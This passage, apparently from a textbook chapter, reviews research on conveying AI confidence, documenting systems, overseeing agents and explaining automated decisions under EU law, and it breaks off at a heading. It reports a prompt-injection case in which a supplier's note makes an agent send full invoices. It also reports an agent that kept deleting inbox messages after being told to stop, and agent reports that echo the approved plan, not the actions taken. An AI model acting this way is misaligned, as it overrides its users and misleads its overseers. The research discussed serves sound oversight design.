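A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities to measure a model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, "B" 0.15, "C" 0.10 and "D" 0.05, with the rest spread over other tokens. The four add up to 0.75, so its confidence in A is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. This method doesn't work for free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. For short written answers,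 the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

Developers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words. This needs no access to the model's internals, but Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that it is less accurate than reading the model's internal probabilities.

In **repeated sampling**, developers ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the model replies eight times out of ten that the policy covers an operation, the confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much computing as asking once, and a model that always overlooks the same exclusion will give the same wrong answer every time, with a confidence of 100%.

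### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers with a score of 80%, about 80% should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

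calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |confidence − accuracy|

*n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers a confidence score of 90% and 40 answers a confidence score of 60%. If 45 of the first group are right (75%) and 24 of the second group are right (60%), the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

Good calibration alone is not enough to help users find mistakes. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and puts "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

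Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, while improving discrimination usually means changing the model. They also worked out how much discrimination is worth. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone, *a* the AI's accuracy, and *d* the distance between the AI's typical confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). Then:

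joint accuracy = *h* × [*a* × Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*) × Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

*r* = [logit(*h*) − logit(*a*)] / *d* − *d* / 2

The first part covers cases where the AI has low confidence and people use their own answer. The second covers cases where the AI has high confidence, people follow it, and it is right.

If a person who is right 70% of the time alone works with an AI that is right 75% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.60, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 76%. With an AI that is right only 70% of the time but has a discrimination of 0.85, it gives 81%. The less accurate AI helps more because the person can see when to ignore it. The formula assumes that people know their own accuracy and always make the best use of the score, which real people don't. Still, when Li and Steyvers had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in a moving display, better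 discrimination by the AI improved their decisions.

### What people think the model knows

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so people have to guess from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 people could do this with three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

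The models' internal confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with a discrimination score of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations conveyed little of the information in the models about which answers were doubtful.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to matter.

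The researchers then looked at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low scores and "I am sure" for high ones. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had shown people all the wordings in a mixed order and selected the matching cases afterwards, rather than running this as a live system.

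However, people's own answers to the questions did not improve. They could now see which of the AI's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them. When a chatbot's users can't replace doubtful answers themselves, a low confidence score should come with a referral to someone who knows the answer.

### Putting doubt into words

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. People did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after the similar phrase "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact figures may differ in a larger sample.

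In their medical experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues compared doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…"). The 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions, and could use any other source they liked. The AI was right on four. In the two groups that saw doubt, it appeared on half the answers, chosen at random:

| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
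|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal expressions of doubt improved accuracy less, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The breakdown in the table comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that accuracy rose because people caught more of the AI's mistakes, without becoming less accurate when the AI was right.

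People without the AI still did far better on the questions it got wrong. Nearly all of them searched the web, while few people with the AI did, and those with the AI were faster. A more accurate AI would compare better, but it would have the same effect on people's searching.

The experiment assigned hedges at random, so it measured their effect on both right and wrong answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. On those figures, a hedge helps only if the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. A chatbot that hedged every answer would reduce users' expected accuracy on most of them, so hedges need to be based on a well-calibrated confidence score.

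Wording doubt in the first person was more effective but less popular, as was the case with Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs. People's willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person doubt, 3.36 with impersonal doubt and 3.25 when no doubt was expressed.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

The largest experiment on these indicators found very small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with either no indicator or one of five: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that expressed confidence or doubt.

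People rated right answers at 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones at 3.63, although the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those who saw high confidence rated the answer at 3.77 and those who saw low confidence at 3.62. Low confidence therefore lowered the rating by only 0.15 points, about as much as an actual error did. The type of indicator made no significant difference to perceived accuracy once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

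The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked again about trust and their overall impression. The differences between indicators disappeared, which isn't surprising, since people who know whether an answer is right no longer need a guess. In ordinary use nobody tells them, so the small effects beforehand matter more. Those effects might be larger in practice, because people in the study were rating a screenshot about somebody else's question and had no decision to make.

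Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when people learned that the answer was wrong and rose by only 0.45 when they learned it was right. It fell further when the wrong answer had been shown with high confidence than with low. The researchers suggest setting confidence indicators conservatively.

Their interviews offer one reason the indicators did so little. All the participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

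A designer can explain what a confidence score means beside the score itself. The insurer's chatbot could display, "In our tests, about 85 in 100 answers with this score were correct." The insurer would have to run those tests and repeat them whenever the model changed. The chatbot could also explain why an answer is uncertain, for example because two clauses seem to conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes research on explaining the sources of a fact-checking model's uncertainty in this way.

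## Describing the whole system and giving users control

A customer who checks one answer from an insurer's chatbot learns whether that answer is right, but not that the chatbot often overlooks exclusions or that last week's update changed how it handles dental cover. Such patterns only appear across many answers, so an explanation of a single answer can't convey them.

Suppose the insurer tests the chatbot on 1,000 questions and it gets 950 right, or 95%. It scores 98% on the 900 routine questions but only 68% on the 100 that depend on an exclusion. After an update, it scores 97% on the routine questions and 77% on the others, so the total is still 950. The overall score doesn't show the change or the weakness on exclusion questions, which a customer with an old knee injury needs to know about.

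### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a standard document that describes a model's inputs and outputs, training, intended uses and ethical issues. It should also break down test results by groups of people or types of case, as in the insurer's example. System cards also describe the product built around the model, including its filters and tools.

Liao and Wortman Vaughan note that language model providers often name broad uses such as "summarization" or show a few sample responses, and that hand-picked samples can give a false impression.

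Writers of such documents often don't know who will read them. In one study that Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe, practitioners documenting a dataset were unsure who their readers would be and how much detail those readers needed. Designers and analysts without training in machine learning can find standard documentation too technical and too long. In Smith and colleagues' survey, builders were far more likely than end users to have heard of or used a system card.

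The insurer could give its developers the full test results and put three lines beside the chat box for customers:

- Good at: finding the clause that covers a treatment.
- Ask our staff about: injuries from before your policy began. The chatbot gets about one in four of these questions wrong.
- Last changed: 3 November. It now makes fewer mistakes about exclusions and slightly more on routine questions.

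This wording is invented, and customers may ignore even three lines. But it answers questions customers are likely to have about limits and change, and the insurer can update it after each round of tests.

### How much developers disclose

The insurer depends on what the model's developer tells it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

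Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this edition raised its requirements for several kinds of disclosure. It also included xAI and Midjourney for the first time, which lowered the average. But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025.

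Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so buyers can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

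The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A large customer like the insurer may therefore be able to get information that the public can't. The index measures only what companies disclose, and a company could score well with documents that few of its users understand.

### Correcting a wrong mental model

People's mental models tend to be incomplete and unstable, according to research that Liao and Wortman Vaughan summarise. People mix up the parts of a system and favour simple rules. After three good answers, a customer might conclude that the chatbot "knows my policy". This belief can last a long time, because most answers are right and the customer is unlikely to notice a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

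In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it kept succeeding. Another began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that caused automatic checks to fail in two, and had a silent error, which the checks missed, in two.

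The study included an onboarding message and two kinds of feedback that might have corrected people's expectations:

- **A warning at the start.** The instructions said that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. People still fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.
- **Results halfway through.** After three tasks, people saw how their solutions had performed. They had fixed 28% of silent errors before this and fixed 51% afterwards, but their average confidence barely changed. Everyone saw the results, so practice may explain the improvement.
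- **A visible failure.** When a silent error came directly after a task with failed checks, people fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11.

The last comparison involved only 18 people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. It suggests that a failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success can undo this. The warning may have helped somewhat, which can't be checked because everyone had it, but it clearly wasn't enough. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that professional developers also treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

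These results are indirect evidence about mental models, because Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether people fixed errors, not what they believed about the agent. Still, the results give the insurer a reason to put its warning about earlier injuries next to answers on that subject, which would probably be more effective than a tour of the chatbot on a customer's first visit.

### Showing and changing what a chatbot infers about its user

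Knowing about a fault is of limited use to people who can't do anything about it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan report that transparency without control leaves people frustrated, and warn that it can give them a false sense of power. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who became more annoyed with an agent as highlighting revealed what it had done. The participant asked, "why didn't you do that?"

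*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that sits beside a chatbot and displays estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These are inferred from the chatbot's activations, the numbers a neural network calculates as it processes text. The user can change any of these estimates and get a new answer.

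**Reading the activations.** The researchers used Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. For each category, such as "older adult", they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability:

*p* = σ(*x* · *θ*)

*x* is a list of 5,120 activations from one layer of the network, *θ* is a list of weights, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With only two activations, 1.2 and −0.5, and weights of 2 and 1, the weighted sum would be 1.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9. σ(1.9) is 0.87, so the dashboard would show 87%.

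To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. They had no suitable real ones, so they used language models to role-play the users in 13,900 conversations. After each conversation, they added a message such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the activations at the end of that message. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training, though the users in these were also artificial.

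**Changing the activations.** A chatbot's activations could contain a user's age without affecting its answers. The researchers therefore tested whether changing the activations changed the answers:

new *x* = *x* + *N* × *v*

The vector *v* is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a category, and *N* sets the size of the push. The push used *N* = 8 in ten layers and was repeated until the answer was complete. The directions came from a second set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message, because directions from these probes changed the answers more reliably.

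For each characteristic, the chatbot answered 30 questions twice, for example once as if to an adolescent and once as if to an older adult. GPT-4 then correctly identified which answer was which for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some changes were troubling. For example, the chatbot had suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available.

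In a user study, nineteen people used an ordinary chatbot, then a version with the dashboard but no controls, then the full version with controls. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, 78% of the dashboard's guesses about users' age, gender and education level were correct. Averaged over whole conversations, the dashboard was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

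Some participants had not known that a chatbot could make inferences about them. Nearly half found biased answers, many by changing the settings. One who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day trip after choosing a low socioeconomic status. A woman who got better answers by setting her gender to male said it "made me sad". Five people described the display as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the inferences (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00).

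The study shows that a live display can correct users' mental model of a chatbot in at least one respect, by showing them that it treats people differently. It did not test whether people made better decisions. Most participants were students or researchers, and the system covered one model. The Hawaii answer also shows that a control can change the facts a chatbot gives as well as its tone, so a designer would need to check what each setting does before offering it.

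Researchers have since developed tools that describe a model's activations in words, such as Activation Oracles. Conklin and North (2026) list several in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* and cite a test in which such techniques did not help AI agents predict how a model's behaviour would change in different circumstances. They recommend testing whether people make better decisions with any display of activations than with the conversation text alone.

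### When the chatbot asks first

A chatbot can also ask people for information about themselves instead of inferring it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people making decisions about purchases, trips and similar plans. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, one proposed a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it within one week.

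| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked the recommendations less. They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the mistake concerned a subject they had answered a question about, and 43% otherwise. The recommendations always followed their stated preferences, which may have reassured them that everything else about that subject was right too. A designer who adds such questions could list the person's firm requirements beside the recommendation, each with the fact that shows whether it is met.

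### Whether people notice errors in an agent's record

An agent that books a trip or files an insurance claim may take dozens of steps. In three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well people check the record of such steps.

In the first, people worked with an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one. Only three people noticed, and none of the three found the right total.

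The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. When the result was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain some of the gap. People who missed errors often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, because a sensible series of steps can still contain an error, such as a wrong price.

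The third study linked the checklist to the full record and compared this design with the ordinary display:

| | Ordinary display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the result correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong result, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was too small to mean much with 12 people. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger, though also uncertain. The checklist put a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the ticks reassured people.

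Many users don't read the record. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on the reasoning that an agent displayed. People are more likely to read the short report that an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with automatic logs from 5,851 coding sessions. A report mentioned about one in 11 actions, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

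A good summary leaves a lot out, so these figures don't prove the reports were bad. But reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. The more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A person who approved the plan could therefore read the report and see nothing unexpected. The study can't show how often reports made false claims, because the automatic method for checking them agreed with a human reader in only 55 of 99 cases.

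An interface can avoid some of this by taking its record from the log rather than from the agent's own account. If it shows a plan at the start, it should mark the steps that the agent skipped, added or changed.

### Asking before a consequential step

Many agents ask for approval before they send, buy or delete something. The request may look harmless if it doesn't show the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

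Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the request showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved safe requests | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file, tool and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
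| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the final version, people read that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. They had to decide for themselves whether that was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but after statistical adjustment the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

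Real users would rarely find that half the requests they see are unsafe, so they would probably be less alert. The statements in the study were also always correct, whereas the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, so it would give no warning about roughly one in nine.

Frequent requests also lead some users to let an agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with people's files. In 80 of them, users had done this because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

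Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether letting people set rules in advance protects them from an agent's overreach. In the study, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

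People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and those who had the language model's help blocked 53.9%. People who set rules blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They received fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time when Yan included the time spent setting rules. All three groups felt similarly in control.

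Some people may have welcomed the extra actions, which weakens Yan's result. For instance, most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The result is also weaker because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that set rules. Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat users' feeling of control as evidence that they are protected.

### Stopping, undoing and revising

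People can't catch every problem by approving an agent's actions, so they also need a way to interrupt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often.

The interface itself has to be able to stop an agent, because the agent may ignore a request to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued after being told to stop.

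Making actions reversible reduces the damage from a late stop. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible, and stricter controls for actions with greater consequences. If the insurer's chatbot could file claims, the team might divide the work like this:

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| Look up the policy | Record it in the log, without asking |
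| Fill in the claim form | Save a draft that the customer can edit or discard |
| Send medical records to a hospital | Ask first, showing the records, the recipient and any limits the customer set |
| Submit the claim | Show the finished claim, then allow an hour to cancel |

The customer would approve two steps instead of every search and form field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. None of the experiments above tested an undo button or a delay, so the insurer would have to find out whether customers notice mistakes in time to use either.

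Undoing one action doesn't correct the misunderstanding that led to it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to return to the step where an agent went wrong, change it and continue from there. Conklin and North's proposal would allow something similar in long conversations with a reasoning model.

Their workspace stores each question and answer on a "Knowledge Card", with any available reasoning, the user's notes and a record of where everything came from. A user could reject an assumption in the reasoning or add a comment. The model would then continue from the edited version on a new branch, leaving the original conversation intact for comparison. In their example, a user asks for the "brother animal of a fox" and then adds that the phrase may come from a children's book.

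The prototype displays conversations beside the reasoning and links each passage to a diagram. It does not yet let edits change what the model does next. Adding this will be difficult because an assumption deleted from one card may remain in a later answer or summary. Some companies also encrypt a model's reasoning, so a user can't confirm that an edit has removed the assumption.

Conklin and North have no results from users yet. They plan to compare the workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows the raw reasoning, and to count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. In another test, people will have to correct an early assumption that later answers have reused. They say that finding little benefit in well-matched comparisons will count against the design, even if people prefer it.

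## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant cannot interrupt it the way a user can interrupt an agent. The applicant did not choose the system and may never see it. They will want to know whether the decision was right and what to do next, and an explanation that answers one of these questions may not answer the other.

### Turning a counterfactual into something a person can do

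Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within their power. A counterfactual explanation offers recourse only if the person can make the change it describes.

Suppose a bank's model adds up points, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 100. An applicant earns £24,000, owes £9,000, missed one payment last year and has 88 points. Each missed payment costs 12 points, every £250 of debt costs one, and every £500 of income adds one. Three different changes would each supply the missing 12 points. To compare their sizes, the bank's software divides each change by the amount that applicants typically differ from one another:

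| Change | Size | Can this applicant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 | No, it is in the past |
| £3,000 less debt | 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.60 | Yes, by repaying £250 a month for a year |
| £6,000 more income | 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.75 | No, they care for a parent and can't work longer hours |

A search for the smallest change would tell the applicant that they would have got the loan if they had not missed a payment. A search for recourse first removes the changes that the person can't make. Let *x* be the applicant's record, *a* a change to it and *A* the set of changes that are feasible for this person. The software then looks for:

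the *a* in *A* with the lowest cost(*a*), such that score(*x* + *a*) ≥ 100

Here *A* contains only debt repayments, so the answer is to repay £3,000, although that is a larger change than the impossible one.

Finding out what belongs in *A* is the difficult part. Developers can exclude past events for everyone, as the hospital team did with earlier emergency visits, but the bank will only learn that this applicant can't work longer hours by asking. How hard a change is also depends on the person, since someone who can spare £50 a month would need five years to repay £3,000. If no feasible change reaches 100 points, the bank should say so. An auditor could count the applicants in that position and check whether they are more common in some groups.

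Advice can also go out of date, because the bank may have replaced the model by the time the applicant has made a year of repayments. A bank that expects people to act on its advice could promise to approve the loan if the debt falls to £6,000 within 12 months and nothing else gets worse.

For some decisions, recourse makes little sense. If a rejected job candidate spends a year gaining a qualification, the job will already be filled. No agency should advise a benefit claimant to earn less in order to qualify; the claimant needs to know whether the agency applied the rules correctly.

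Recourse assumes that the decision was right. A loan applicant can't undo a missed payment, but if the letter mentions it, they know which record to check. If they paid on time and the bank's data is wrong, correcting it would raise their score to 100 at once. If the letter mentioned only the feasible change, they would spend a year repaying debt because of someone else's mistake.

### Explanations and the feeling of fairness

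Many experiments on explaining decisions to the people affected measure whether the decision seems fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people descriptions of a fictional process for approving loans for either a holiday or a home. The descriptions varied in whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision.

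Explanations made people rate the information applicants received as fairer, and a right to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the size of the stakes affected either rating. In exploratory analyses, oversight seemed to make the process look less consistent and more biased. Even when the process included an appeal, some people felt that applicants had little voice or influence.

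These ratings can't show whether a process is fair. People also tend to judge a process as fairer when its outcome favours them, so someone a bank has just turned down might react differently from a participant reading about a fictional loan.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; final version 2024) shows how much perceived and actual fairness can differ. In its experiment, participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with the help of an AI's recommendation. The AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes. One group saw gendered words highlighted, a second saw job-relevant words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation. The explanations for the first two groups came from different models that gave the same recommendations.

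In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people thought the AI was less fair when its explanation highlighted gendered words, and they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it than people who saw job-related words. But neither kind of explanation made people more accurate or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

The explanations did change how errors were distributed between men and women. Researchers call outcomes distributively fair when, for example, error rates are similar across groups. Highlighting gendered words narrowed the gap between men's and women's error rates, because people labelled more women as professors, whether or not they were professors. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

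The gap in error rates between women and men can narrow even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose the AI labels 10 of 50 women professors as teachers, but only four of 50 men professors. Reviewers who suspect bias change the label of eight women from teacher to professor, and four of the eight really are professors. The error rate for women professors falls from 20% to 12%, closer to the men's 8%. But four women teachers now have the wrong label, which offsets the four corrections.

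The result for job-related words is more worrying. People accepted stereotyped recommendations more readily because the explanation seemed legitimate. A bank could accidentally produce the same effect by removing gender from its model but keeping part-time work as a factor. Its letters would never mention gender, yet the model might still wrongly refuse more women than men. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which people trusted an AI about as much with explanations that conveyed nothing about it as with real ones.

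The participants in the biography experiment made decisions about other people. A refused applicant is less able to notice bias, because they see only one decision and cannot calculate an error rate.

### What contesting a decision requires

To contest a decision is to object to it and ask for it to change. Explanations usually concern the outcome, which is enough for some objections but not for others. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023), a paper that proposes a research direction and reports no experiment, the argument is that people also need the reasons for developing and using the system in the first place. The loan applicant might object in several ways:

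| Objection | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|
| "I made that payment on time." | The data the bank used, and a way to correct it |
| "I missed it because I was in hospital." | A person with the authority to depart from the score |
| "One missed payment shouldn't count for so much." | The bank's reasons for the rule, and evidence that it predicts who repays |
| "You wrongly refuse more women than men." | Error rates for each group, probably from an auditor or regulator |

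The hospital objection creates a conflict between applying the same standards to everyone and considering personal circumstances. Participants in the study by Yurrita and colleagues wanted the process to do both. A bank can reduce the conflict by publishing which kinds of circumstances justify an exception and recording why each reviewer allowed or refused one.

An appeal also needs a reviewer who doesn't simply repeat the model's decision. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers should consider the applicant's evidence before they see the score, since people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the interface was designed to make them think before accepting one. The reviewer needs enough time, a deadline and the power to reverse the decision. If the appeal reveals a fault that affects other applicants, someone has to reopen their cases, because most of them will never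 appeal.

### The EU's right to information about automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them.

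In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). This makes it hard for a credit agency to argue that it only supplies the score and that the lender makes the decision.

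In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information CK received suggested a very good credit standing, even though the assessment had led to the refusal.

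The judgment entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and let them see which of their personal data the system used. A company can't satisfy this by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. For a credit profile, the court said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

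Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company must give information it considers secret to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did.

The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, though the court did not use that term. Suppose a bank has a language model write its refusal letters. If a letter gives sensible reasons that had no influence on the score, it should fail the court's test, however clear it is. A counterfactual is easier to verify, because the bank can change the data, run the model again and see whether the result changes.

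### Article 86 of the AI Act

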